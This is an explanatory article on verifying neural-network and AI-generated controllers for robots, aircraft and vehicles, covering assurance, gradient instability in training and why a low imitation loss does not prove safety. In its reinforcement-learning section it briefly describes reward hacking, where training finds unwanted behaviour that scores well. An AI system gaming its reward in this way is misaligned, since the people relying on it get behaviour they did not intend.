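# Verifying learned and generated controllers before they run physical systems

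## What learned and generated controllers are, and what must be shown about them

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system. Cruise control, for example, takes a car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules by hand, from equations they understood. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by optimisation on data or trial runs. A generated controller is one whose code, settings or weights another AI model produced. Researchers have run such controllers on robots and propose them for aircraft, factories and data centres. Before one of them controls anything that can hurt people, somebody has to show that it is acceptably safe, which involves several tasks that are easy to confuse.

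### A controller with one weight

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position and speed, and an action is whatever the controller applies to it, such as a steering angle. In the smallest useful example the state is a single number x, say the distance in metres between a car and the middle of its lane. At every time step it changes by the rule

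x' = 1.2x + u

where x' is the next value of x and u is the steering action. Without steering, the error grows by a fifth at each step. Let the controller be u = -θx, which steers against the error in proportion to its size. The number θ is this controller's only weight. Substituting the controller into the plant gives

x' = 1.2x - θx = (1.2 - θ)x

This last equation describes the closed loop, in which the controller and plant run together and each action changes the state that determines the next action. After t steps, the state is its starting value times (1.2 - θ)^t. So the state shrinks towards zero only if 1.2 - θ is between -1 and 1, which means θ must be between 0.2 and 2.2.

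| θ | Factor 1.2 - θ | State after 10 steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | -0.8 | 0.107 |
| 2.5 | -1.3 | 13.8 |

With θ = 2.5, the controller u = -2.5x always steers in the right direction, but every correction overshoots and leaves the car farther from x = 0 than before, on the other side. The fault exists only in the combination of this formula and this plant.

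Real plants have many state variables and rarely obey linear equations, but the same form applies. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and the controller as u(t) = π(x(t)), so the closed loop is x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). This equation has no single factor that gives the answer.

### How training sets the weights

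In imitation learning, an expert operates the plant while a program records each state and the expert's action in it. Training then adjusts the controller's weights until its actions match the record. If the expert steers with θ = 0.7, the record holds pairs such as x = 2, u = -1.4, and a least-squares fit recovers 0.7 at once. The weakness of this method is that the record covers only the states the expert visits. A good driver seldom strays far from the middle of the lane, so the record contains few examples of returning from the edge. A network with thousands of weights can match the recorded states closely and behave quite differently from the expert elsewhere. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list this kind of overfitting as one way demonstrations lead to unsafe behaviour.

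Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step, and the controller runs many times from various starting states, mostly in simulation. Each run is called a rollout, and its total reward is the return. For the lane example, the reward could be -x², which is highest in the middle of the lane. The training algorithm varies the actions slightly, compares the returns and shifts the weights towards whatever scored better. It needs only the plant's responses, not equations for the plant. But training does not account for anything the designer left out of the reward. If unwanted behaviour earns a high return, training may well find it, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

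The third method, differentiation through a simulator, uses calculus instead of trial and error. If the simulator consists of differentiable equations, a program can apply the chain rule through an entire rollout and compute how the outcome changes with each weight. Two steps of the running example give a final state of (1.2 - θ)²x₀, where x₀ is the starting state. If the loss, the quantity to minimize, is the square of that final state, then its derivative with respect to θ is -4(1.2 - θ)³x₀². At θ = 0.7 and x₀ = 1 this equals -0.5, so raising θ lowers the loss, and a gradient update moves θ up towards 1.2. The derivative is exact for the simulator, which is only a model of the car.

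The closed loop does not depend on where θ came from. A value of 0.7 gives the factor 0.5 whether it came from an expert, a reward, a derivative or another AI model.

### Controllers that another model produces

A language model can write the controller as code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Control Scientist*, divide the job among three language-model agents. The first turns a request such as "avoid overshoot" into numerical limits. The second writes the code and revises it until it passes checks of syntax and basic control theory. The third sets the range of parameters to search, but a numerical optimiser does the searching because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. Wang and colleagues explain that general-purpose code generators do poorly here because correct syntax and the expected outputs are enough for most software, but control code must also respect physical laws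 and keep the closed loop stable.

A more modest use of the model is to choose settings for a conventional controller, usually a PID controller. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The multipliers of these terms are called gains, and θ in the running example is a proportional gain. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a language model that maps a description of a chemical process to PID gains. The model is trained first on examples of good gains and then by reinforcement learning with rewards for stability and performance, because a model that only copies gains may reproduce its training examples without learning how stability depends on the gains.

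A model can also output network weights directly. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another. In *DISC* (2026), a hypernetwork turns a plain-language instruction into a small network for that one task, which then runs by itself. The hypernetwork in *DCoPilot* (2026) produces controllers for data centres from an operating specification, and each new controller goes into service immediately. Diffusion models, familiar from image generation, start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until usable weights remain. In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) generated controllers this way for Atari games and simulated bodies. In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so for a real humanoid robot, with 30,000 to 40,000 weights per controller. A newly generated network has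 no training history and has never run in a closed loop.

### Safety, stability and the operating domain

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must never be in the conference room while people are using it. For the car, the requirement might be that x stays between -1.5 and 1.5 at every step. A single step outside that range violates the requirement, even if every other step is within it.

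The closed loop is stable around a target state if small disturbances stay small and die away, which in the running example is the condition on 1.2 - θ. Even in this example, neither stability nor safety implies the other. With θ = 0.2 the factor is exactly 1, so a car that starts one metre off centre stays there forever, which is safe but not stable in this sense. With θ = 2 the loop is stable, but a car at x = 1.5 moves next to x = -1.2 and would hit a barrier at x = -1.

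Both requirements concern the plant. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) distinguishes two lines of research on this basis. Checks on a neural network by itself usually concern its outputs, while checks on a closed loop concern the states that the plant reaches. A guarantee about outputs, such as that a steering command never exceeds some limit, does not ensure that the car stays on the road.

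Neither requirement means much without an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the controller is allowed to run. Suppose the steering can shift the car by at most 0.4 metres per step. From x = 2, the best available action leads to 1.2 × 2 - 0.4 = 2, so the car only holds its position. From anywhere further out, it drifts away whatever θ is. The domain must therefore exclude starting positions 2 metres or more from the middle if the car is to return there. It must also state which surroundings the car may operate in. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests that authorities ask applicants at the outset what the boundaries of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for.

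Those boundaries are hard to draw. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers, the regulator's representatives and others to agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, including known abnormal ones. They also concede that these conditions are, for most practical purposes, unbounded, so a network may at any time receive an ordinary input that its training did not prepare it for.

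### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks whether a product meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering guidance defines it as proof of compliance with each "shall" statement in the requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. For a controller with θ = 0.7 and the requirement that the error shall shrink, the analysis takes one line: 1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5, which is less than 1. For neural networks, the analysis is a field of its own. One common approach uses certificates, which are mathematical functions whose properties prove that the closed loop is stable or safe. A weaker method, falsification, searches for a run that violates the specification. Finding such a run proves that the controller doesn't meet the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it does.

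Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one for the real world. In NASA's terms, the product must accomplish its intended purpose in the intended environment. Here, that includes checking whether 1.2 is the right number for this car on this road. If ice raises it to 1.8, the closed-loop factor with θ = 0.7 becomes 1.1 and the car slides out of its lane. The proof is still correct for 1.2, but it doesn't cover 1.8. The requirement may also be wrong. For example, staying near the middle of the lane doesn't keep the car safe when a lorry has stopped there.

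Assurance is the broader question of whether confidence in the system as a whole is justified. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, defines assurance as all the activities and documents that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". The risks need not be zero, but a good record so far is not sufficient justification. Paul and colleagues base their case for an aircraft component on three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the stakeholders wanted, which roughly corresponds to validation. Correctness means that the implementation has that behaviour under foreseeable conditions, which roughly corresponds to verification. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond what the requirements call for does no unacceptable harm.

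### An obstacle that the sensors miss

Suppose engineers have proved that a robot's controller never brings it within one metre of an obstacle, but the proof covers only obstacles that the robot's laser scanner detects. If a glass door stands across the corridor, the beam passes through it, the scanner registers free space, and the robot drives into the glass.

The verification was sound, and its theorem about every obstacle the scanner reports is still true. Validation failed because the people in the corridor care about real obstacles, whether or not the scanner reports them. The assurance also failed because nobody had evidence for its premise that the scanner reports everything in the way.

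Including the sensors in the theorem would address this problem, but it is hard to do. Tran and Xiang wrote in 2020 that the verification methods of the time could not handle closed loops with perception components, partly because the computations grew too large. Verifiers have become much faster since then, and Li and colleagues describe one that can process tens of thousands of regions of the state space at once on a graphics processor. But the proof also needs a formal model of the environment, which Tran and Xiang thought it unreasonable to expect. A proof about glass doors, for example, needs a mathematical description of how they appear to a scanner in every light and at every angle.

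Paul and colleagues study an aviation version of the problem, a hypothetical system in which neural networks use camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centre line. The flight management system steers by those estimates after touchdown. A misleading estimate leads to unsafe steering even if everything downstream works as specified, and they class that failure as catastrophic. Their tests on simulated images suggest that unfamiliar lighting could cause it. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 on other morning images and 103.4 on night images. A network trained on all lighting conditions scored 15.7 on night images, still about five times its morning score.

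The design has three cameras, each with its own network, and requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check can miss errors that the networks share, since networks with the same gaps in their training data can be wrong together and may still agree.

### Why reading the program is not enough

Conventional review of safety-critical software depends on tracing. Engineers derive the system's requirements from the aircraft's, then derive each component's requirements from the system's, and can explain every link down to the code. A reviewer who finds the line "if the gap is under two metres, brake" can say which requirement it serves. The FAA's roadmap states that learning breaks these links. The lowest level of the design is now a network with perhaps thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no single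 weight corresponds to a requirement. It is also harder to list how a component can fail and with what effects, since engineers may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour in advance. Innocuity is hard to show because nobody can identify which part of a network the requirements do not call for.

Reviewers can look at the training instead. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and in June 2026 it extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning. The lowest-level requirement in the runway example is therefore that the training set shall exercise all known non-adversarial variations of the input that can affect the output. This is sensible, but a requirement on the training data doesn't establish how the trained network behaves. Inspecting the weights doesn't establish it either, so the evidence has to come from proofs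 over ranges of states, tests of the closed loop and monitoring in operation.

Generated code restores the link from requirement to line because people can read it, but reading it does not show how the closed loop will behave. For example, the line u = -2.5x is short and clear and passes any test that compares its output with the formula, yet the closed loop diverges when this controller runs the plant with the factor 1.2.

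The FAA also separates learned systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep changing. With fixed weights, engineers can complete the design-stage assurance before the controller enters service, and they must repeat it for every retrained version. A generator that produces a new controller for each instruction does so in seconds, far faster than engineers could complete this assurance for each one.

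## How gradient updates become numerically unstable

A training run is a long series of gradient updates. Occasionally, the gradient used in an update is a billion times larger than usual, infinite, or so sensitive to rounding that another processor would compute a different direction. This is numerical instability, in which a computation amplifies small errors or the effects of rare samples until its result is useless or erratic.

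Numerical instability is different from instability of the plant, and either can occur without the other. With θ = 2.5, the lane-keeping car's closed loop diverges, but the derivative of the two-step loss, -4(1.2 - θ)³x₀², is only 8.8 for x₀ = 1. It also has the right sign, since a gradient update would lower θ towards the stable range. Conversely, the derivative can be huge while the plant behaves well. Numerical instability has three separate causes: long products of derivatives, single derivatives that are very large or undefined, and rounding.

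### Long products of derivatives

Write one step of the closed loop as x(t+1) = Φ(x(t), θ), where Φ combines the plant and the controller. Changing θ affects x(t+1) directly, through the action at step t, and also indirectly, because earlier actions have already changed x(t). The chain rule adds the two effects:

dx(t+1)/dθ = A(t) · dx(t)/dθ + B(t)

Here A(t) is the derivative of Φ with respect to the state and B(t) its derivative with respect to θ, both taken at step t. When there are many state variables, A(t) is a matrix, called a Jacobian. The starting state does not depend on θ, so substituting the equation into itself gives

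dx(T)/dθ = B(T-1) + A(T-1)B(T-2) + … + A(T-1)A(T-2)···A(1)B(0)

The last term is the effect of the first action, which reaches the end of the rollout through a product of T - 1 Jacobians.

For the car, A(t) is 1.2 - θ and B(t) is -x(t), which equals -(1.2 - θ)^t x₀. All T terms are therefore equal, so their sum is -T(1.2 - θ)^(T-1) x₀. The table gives this derivative for a car that starts one metre off centre.

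| θ | Factor 1.2 - θ | Derivative after 10 steps | Derivative after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | -51.6 | -6.9 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 1 | -10 | -100 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | -0.02 | -1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 2.5 | -1.3 | 106 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |

With θ = 0 and 100 steps, the derivative of the final state with respect to θ is about -6.9 billion times the starting state. Engineers call this an exploding gradient, and they call the tiny value at θ = 0.7 a vanishing gradient.

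The derivative of -6.9 billion is correct but of little use in training. Without steering, the simulated car ends up 83 million metres from the middle of its lane. A linear estimate from the derivative predicts that raising θ by 0.012 would bring this error to zero, but doing so leaves 37 per cent of it, or 30 million metres. If the loss is the square of the final state, its derivative is about -10¹⁸ at θ = 0 and about -10⁻⁷ at θ = 0.3, so a step size that suits one value of θ is useless at the other.

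In this linear example, the same factor governs the car's error and the gradient, so both explode over a long rollout. In a nonlinear system, the gradient can explode even when the state stays bounded. For example, under the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part", the state stays between 0 and 1, so it might satisfy a safety requirement indefinitely, but its derivative with respect to the starting state doubles at every step and exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps. Such a system is called chaotic because tiny differences between its states grow exponentially while the states themselves stay within bounds.

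Metz, Freeman and colleagues described the problem in general terms earlier, in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), and trace it back to climate modelling around 2000. They explain it using the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. If the largest is typically above 1 in size, the product of Jacobians tends to grow exponentially. They tested this on Ant, a simulated walking robot whose controller chose its actions partly at random. The loss averaged over many random runs varied smoothly with the weights, but the gradients from single runs spread out exponentially as the rollouts got longer. Halving the error by averaging takes four times as many runs. They used double precision, so coarse rounding does not explain the results. When they shrank the controller's initial weights to a hundredth of their size, the eigenvalues moved close to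 1 and the gradients stopped exploding, although the robot's physics had not changed.

The chain of derivatives can also lie inside the controller. Some newer controllers produce each action by refining random numbers over several passes through a network, so the derivative has to be calculated back through every pass. Earlier work reported that this kind of training was unstable because of the repeated passes. *VINE* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the instability to how the sampler uses noise. Its method mixes fresh noise into the current estimate before each pass, and training was then stable through all ten passes.

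### Contact, and controllers with little randomness

A single factor in the product can be very large by itself, and in robotics the usual cause is contact. The ground exerts no force on a foot just above it and a large force on a foot pressed slightly into it. If the simulator treats the ground as a stiff spring, the derivative of the force with respect to height jumps from zero to the spring's full stiffness when the foot touches the ground, and is undefined at that exact point. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) illustrates this on a simulated humanoid, where gradients from different samples agree while nothing touches and diverge sharply at stiff contacts.

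Some derivatives near contact have no upper limit. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) found two such cases on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints, and neither requires the robot to be falling. One occurs when the feet almost touch. The direction of a contact force depends on the line between the two bodies, and if they are a distance r apart, moving one sideways by a small amount d turns that line by about d/r. The derivative is therefore 1/r, which is 100 per metre at one centimetre and a million per metre at one micrometre. In training windows of 64 steps, such states amplified the gradient by up to 4.9 × 10²¹. The other occurs when the feet cross. The simulator represents body parts as capsules, and when two capsules are almost parallel, a slight rotation moves their closest points a long way. In states Lu and Chen constructed to test this, one control step multiplied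 the gradient by up to 3.6 × 10⁸.

Reinforcement learning without simulator derivatives has a related weakness. The standard method for robots, proximal policy optimization (PPO), lets the controller draw each action a from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To make the better actions more likely, training needs the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean. The log-probability is -(a - μ)²/(2σ²) plus terms without μ, so the derivative is

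(a - μ)/σ²

A typical action lies about σ from the mean, so the typical size of this derivative is 1/σ, which is 10 when σ = 0.1 and 1,000 when σ = 0.001. The controller's gradients therefore grow as its choice of action becomes less random.

*Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2020) reduces the problem to a one-step task with no plant. The controller receives a random number, draws an action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and receives a penalty of a². The best action is therefore always zero. The true derivative of the average penalty with respect to μ is 2μ, or 0.2 at μ = 0.1. But PPO multiplies (a - μ)/σ² by an estimate of how good the action was. With σ = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in that estimate typically adds a term of magnitude about 10, fifty times the true derivative, so μ may jump far from a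 nearly correct value. In the paper's experiments, PPO oscillated and diverged. Adding a bonus for randomness stabilised training but made the final penalty worse. Setting a minimum variance lowered the penalty without removing the instability, and limiting each update more tightly only delayed it.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Single precision, a common number format on graphics processors, keeps 24 significant binary digits. At 2^24, which is 16,777,216, the next larger number it can hold is 16,777,218. Adding 1 gives a value halfway between the two, and the usual rounding rule sends it back to 2^24. So

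(2^24 + 1) - 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 - 2^24) + 1 = 1

The three numbers are the same in both lines of arithmetic. Only the order differs.

Every gradient is a sum over many samples, and different hardware adds them in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor may divide the sum among thousands of parallel lanes, whereas an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. They call a program deterministic if it repeats its result on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different machines. They made their language model reproducible partly by fixing one order of addition everywhere, which sacrificed some speed. The order can also vary between runs on a single machine, because in some parallel programs each thread adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity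 on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines deterministic replacements for these operations and notes that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to such differences.

Adding gradients in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the sum. The order matters more when one sample's gradient is much larger than the others. Suppose one gradient has size 2.2 billion and 131,071 others have size 1. Near 2.2 billion, single-precision numbers are 256 apart. If the program starts with the large gradient and adds the others one by one, each addition rounds back to the same total, and the small gradients contribute nothing. If it adds the small ones first, the final total includes almost exactly their full sum.

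Rounding can also affect gradients through the dynamics being simulated. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a November 2026 survey of differentiable simulation, Shu, Huang and colleagues simulated a chain of masses joined by springs and differentiated a loss with respect to the springs' stiffness, in both single and double precision. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, was close to 1 up to 40 steps, then fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320. On other hardware, it was 0.25 at 320 steps. The gradients did not explode, so an alarm for large gradients would not have gone off, and the two values of the loss differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand.

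To locate the fault, Shu and colleagues varied the precision of each part separately. The cosine stayed above 0.999 when they simulated the motion in double precision and calculated only the derivatives in single, but it collapsed again when they swapped the precisions. Single precision was therefore accurate enough for the derivative arithmetic, and the collapse came from tiny errors in the states at which the program evaluated the derivatives. These errors arise in training and simulation; rounding inside the finished controller is a separate problem for anyone who wants to prove properties of it.

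### One sample in a batch of 131,072

The older method in the ∇Mimic measurements is short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC). Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues designed it after finding gradients larger than 10⁶ in a 1,000-step humanoid task (*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, 2022). SHAC cuts each rollout into short windows, typically of 32 steps, and backpropagates only within each window. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after each window.

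Lu and Chen used SHAC to train a G1 controller to imitate 40 recordings of human motion. Their version limits the gradient of the whole batch and stops training if that gradient's size exceeds a million. Every run on their own simulator stopped within minutes. In three runs with detailed logging, training stopped after between 326 and 8,361 updates. The largest single-sample gradient in the stopping update was between 2.2 × 10⁹ and 1.8 × 10¹⁰ times the median. The median and even the 99.9th percentile had stayed flat until then, so most of the batch showed no sign of the coming failure. The simulator adds numbers in a fixed order and returned identical bits from run to run, so changes in the order of addition inside it did not cause the failures.

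Clipping the whole batch fails because one extreme gradient can drown out the rest. Suppose that 131,071 gradients have size 1 and all point the same way, and that one has size 2.2 × 10⁹. In the batch average, the ordinary gradients contribute about 1 and the extreme one about 16,800. Scaling the average down to size 1 keeps these proportions, so the ordinary samples make up less than a ten-thousandth of the update. Clipping stops the weights from jumping wildly, but the update loses almost everything the batch contained about the task.

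The ∇Mimic method clips each sample separately:

new gradient = old gradient × min(1, 3m / size of old gradient)

where m is the median size in the batch. With sizes of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2 and 10⁹, the median is 1, so the last gradient shrinks to 3 and the others stay as they are. The median works as a yardstick because one extreme sample barely affects it. The program applies this rule to the gradient of each action at every step of the backward pass, before it flows on into the controller and earlier states. A later test showed that clipping only at the end of the pass worked about equally well.

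After clipping, the program turns each gradient into a target action and trains the controller towards it. The average change across samples is fixed in radians, so without clipping, one extreme sample could move its own target by about 15 radians, more than two full turns, and leave the others almost where they were. Clipping limits each target's movement to 0.13 radians. When Lu and Chen removed it from their final method, every run collapsed within about 100 updates. With clipping, training reached a score of 0.929, where 1 means perfect imitation, and no run fell in any recording from minute 57 onwards. In one logged run, extreme samples persisted at every stage of training, with the largest typically 10⁴ to 10⁵ times the median.

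This ablation is better evidence for per-sample clipping than the overall comparison with SHAC, which differs from ∇Mimic in several other ways. When the researchers let SHAC clip its exploding updates and continue training, it did learn, but it took 2.6 hours to reach 0.82. ∇Mimic reached that score in 2.5 minutes.

Lu and Chen also tested two controllers from earlier versions of the method on a physical G1, without further training on real-world data. One had trained for 9.8 minutes, and the other was a running average of the weights from a three-hour run. Each performed the same seven trials, which were drawn from five of the training recordings and lasted 9 to 35 seconds. The robot never fell, and a team member held a slack safety strap throughout. With the three-hour controller, the root-mean-square error in joint angle was 3.9 degrees. These results show that a controller can work on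 a physical robot even if its training produced extreme gradients. But fourteen short trials of familiar movements on flat ground give no useful bound on how often the robot would fall elsewhere.

### Wrong derivatives and useless ones

Shu and colleagues distinguish two problems that people tend to call "bad gradients" when training through a simulator fails. Either the program returned something other than the derivative of the simulation it ran, or it returned the right derivative and the optimiser could not use it.

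A convention that looks harmless can produce a wrong derivative. The expression max(0, x) - max(0, -x) always equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But max(0, x) has a corner at x = 0, where software commonly sets its derivative to 0. The program therefore computes the derivative of the whole expression at x = 0 as 0 instead of 1.

A more important case arises in the many simulators that solve an equation at every step by repeated approximation and stop early to save time. The program can differentiate either the approximations it ran or the exact solution they were approaching. For a very stiff chain and one to ten rounds of approximation, Shu and colleagues found that the two derivatives were nearly at right angles, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Training can often tolerate this difference. In 40 fitting problems on a softer, shorter chain, using the wrong derivative left about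 eight times as much loss with a single round of approximation. With two or more rounds, the two derivatives did about equally well if the same truncated solver had produced the target. When a fully converged solver had produced the target, the correct derivative did better every time up to four rounds.

The exploding derivative of the unsteered car is correct but still a poor guide. A derivative of zero can be just as unhelpful. If a robot's hand is not touching an object, a small change in the hand's motion does not affect the object, so no gradient directs the hand towards it. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to training. Likewise, the final position of a ball that has come to rest on a table does not depend on the height from which it fell, so the derivative with respect to that height is zero,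 and a better differentiation program would not change it.

Changing a weight slightly and rerunning the simulation is a good way to detect a wrong derivative, as long as the simulator uses the same settings as in training. This test doesn't detect a derivative that is correct but useless. Detecting that requires other measurements, such as the spread between samples or agreement with a higher-precision run.

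### What the remedies cost

Clipping each sample's gradient biases the average. For example, gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and -10 average -1.2. The per-sample rule cuts the -10 to -3, which changes the average to +0.2 and reverses the direction of the update. This is an improvement if the large gradient came from numerical error, but if it came from a rollout in which the robot was about to fall, clipping has reduced the influence of the most important sample in the batch. ∇Mimic clips 9 to 21 per cent of its samples at each update, far more than the few truly extreme ones. Its good scores suggest that the bias does little harm in motion imitation, where every step provides a detailed reward. Clipping does not always work, however. Metz and colleagues tried many clipping strengths on Ant, and none produced a working controller.

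Short windows limit the number of Jacobians in the product, but they also leave out an action's effects after the window ends, which the critic must estimate. Without a critic, SHAC learned no reasonable controller. Xu and colleagues tested windows of 4 to 128 steps on Ant and got the best results with 16 or 32. The best length depends on the task and method. On the G1, every 16-step run became unstable within minutes because the critic's estimates diverged. Windows of 64 steps worked best there, while 128 steps were stable but slow because each update took longer, so the run completed only half as many. A task whose reward arrives many seconds after the decisive action may have no good window length.

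Smoothed contact replaces the sudden force with one that builds up gradually. According to *DiffContact* (2026), one such method makes the gradients more informative but also alters the simulated contact physics. A controller may then learn to walk on ground softer than any real floor. A newer alternative simulates hard contact and smooths only the derivatives. *Bundled Contact Gradients* does this by averaging over random disturbances near contacts, and reports that a controller trained this way ran on a real humanoid without retraining. However, the optimiser then follows a direction that need not be the gradient of the simulated return. Shu and colleagues point out that it need not be the gradient of any function, so the standard convergence guarantees do not directly apply.

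A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the plant's next state. Training differentiates through this network instead of the simulator. For a typical smooth network, the derivative of one step has an upper limit set by the size of the weights, so no single state can make it infinite. However, the network's derivatives can differ from the simulator's. Lu and Chen computed the model's gradients and the simulator's exact gradients along the same trajectories and found a median cosine of about 0.9 between them. For the largest 0.1% of the exact gradients, the median fell to between 0.39 and 0.67, and some model gradients pointed the opposite way. The model's gradients also still grow over long windows, though from a lower starting level. World models take little compute to run, which made them the faster choice for a while. But on the same simulator and processor, the strongest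 public world-model method that Lu and Chen could find took 2.6 hours to reach a score of 0.890, compared with 17 minutes for ∇Mimic.

Another option is to avoid differentiating the dynamics. Metz and colleagues recommend this when the Jacobians are badly behaved, and PPO easily beat all their gradient-based attempts on Ant. However, PPO needs more data. In the G1 comparison, it used 17 billion simulated steps in six hours and reached 0.721, a score that ∇Mimic passed in a minute and a half. PPO also brings back the division by σ².

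## Why a good training curve does not show that a controller is safe

A controller can be unsafe even if its training had no numerical failures, with every gradient finite and the loss falling smoothly until it levels off near zero. The lane-keeping car shows how this can happen.

An expert steers with θ = 0.25, so the closed-loop factor is 0.95 and any error shrinks by 5 per cent per step. A learner that imitates the expert has a weight of 0.19 after its latest gradient update. In state x the two actions differ by 0.06x, so the imitation loss, which is the mean squared difference between the actions, is only 0.0036 times the mean squared state. If the car in the record is typically 10 cm off centre, the learner's action is typically wrong by 6 mm. But the learner's closed-loop factor is 1.01, so over 1,000 steps an error grows by a factor of about 21,000, from 1 cm to about 210 metres.

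| θ | Loss ÷ mean squared state | Factor | 1 cm error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.0036 | 0.89 | effectively zero |
| 0.25 (expert) | 0 | 0.95 | effectively zero |
| 0.21 | 0.0016 | 0.99 | 0.0004 mm |
| 0.19 | 0.0036 | 1.01 | 210 m |

Learners with θ = 0.31 and θ = 0.19 have the same loss, because squaring the difference from the expert removes its sign. The learner with θ = 0.31 brings the car back to the centre faster than the expert does, but the one with θ = 0.19 is unstable because it is below the stability limit of θ = 0.2. The loss curve has no distinctive feature at that limit. The loss compares single actions in states that the expert visited, and it does not measure what happens when the learner's own errors determine the next state.

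### Gradient variance amplification

Each gradient update uses a small random batch of the recorded data, so its direction is partly random. One batch might leave a weight in the car's controller at 0.21 and another at 0.19. Gradient variance amplification is the growth of such small random differences into large differences in closed-loop behaviour. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* to explain the results of a large set of imitation experiments.

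Their main task was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forwards without falling. They made imitation as easy as they could. The expert was a neural network trained to walk by reinforcement learning. It always chose the same action in the same state, and the simulated physics had no randomness, so only the starting position varied. The expert supplied 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps each. They used 900 for training and 100 to measure the loss on unseen data. The learner's network was larger than the expert's and could in principle have copied it exactly.

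Block and colleagues found that a controller's reward swung widely while its loss on unseen data fell smoothly. They tested the controller after every update between the 40,000th and the 50,000th, always from the same 20 starting positions. The reward varied by more than half of its maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1 per cent of its range.

They also froze the weights at two moments in training, computed gradients from two random batches each time, and tested a 201 × 201 grid of controllers spaced along those two gradient directions. Good and bad controllers lay very close together. At its steepest, the reward changed by at least 20,000 per unit of distance between the weights, on a scale where the expert scores 1. The loss changed by about 50 per unit at its steepest, and its map was nearly a flat slope.

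To find the cause, Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Changing the network's size or type did not stop the swings, nor did the standard methods against overfitting. Unlimited fresh recordings didn't help either, which rules out a shortage of data. Larger batches, a faster decline in the learning rate (the size of each step) and averaging of the weights did help, and all three make the updates less random. This pattern is their main evidence that gradient noise causes the swings and the closed loop magnifies them.

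They also proved that the magnification can be exponential. For a suitable plant and expert, action errors of relative size δ over H steps produce an imitation loss of at most about Hδ², while the lost reward grows like e^(Hδ). Similarly, an action error of δx raises the car's factor from 0.95 to 0.95 + δ per step, which compounds to (0.95 + δ)^1000 over 1,000 steps.

The swings were mild for Ant and almost absent for Humanoid, even though Humanoid has many more state variables than Walker2d. There were no swings in a simple linear system near the edge of stability, because the learners came close enough to the expert to stay stable. They did appear in another simple system, where the run ended as soon as the state crossed a "cliff". A walking robot has cliffs of this kind, since a slightly different push of the foot can decide whether it falls.

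### Averaging the weights

The most effective remedy was also one of the cheapest. Besides the weights that training adjusts, the program keeps a second set and moves it slightly towards the first after every update:

new average = (1 - c) × old average + c × current weights

where c is a small fraction. Engineers call this an exponential moving average, since older weights count for exponentially less. If updates keep throwing the car's weight back and forth between 0.19 and 0.31, half of the checkpoints diverge, but the average settles near 0.25.

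The table shows how averaging changed the range of rewards that Block and colleagues saw in the middle half of training. Each value is the median of three runs, and 1 is the expert's average reward.

| Task and network | Range without averaging | Range with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, default network | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d, transformer | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Hopper, default network | 0.37 | 0.12 |
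| HalfCheetah, default network | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Ant, default network | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid, default network | 0.03 | 0.03 |

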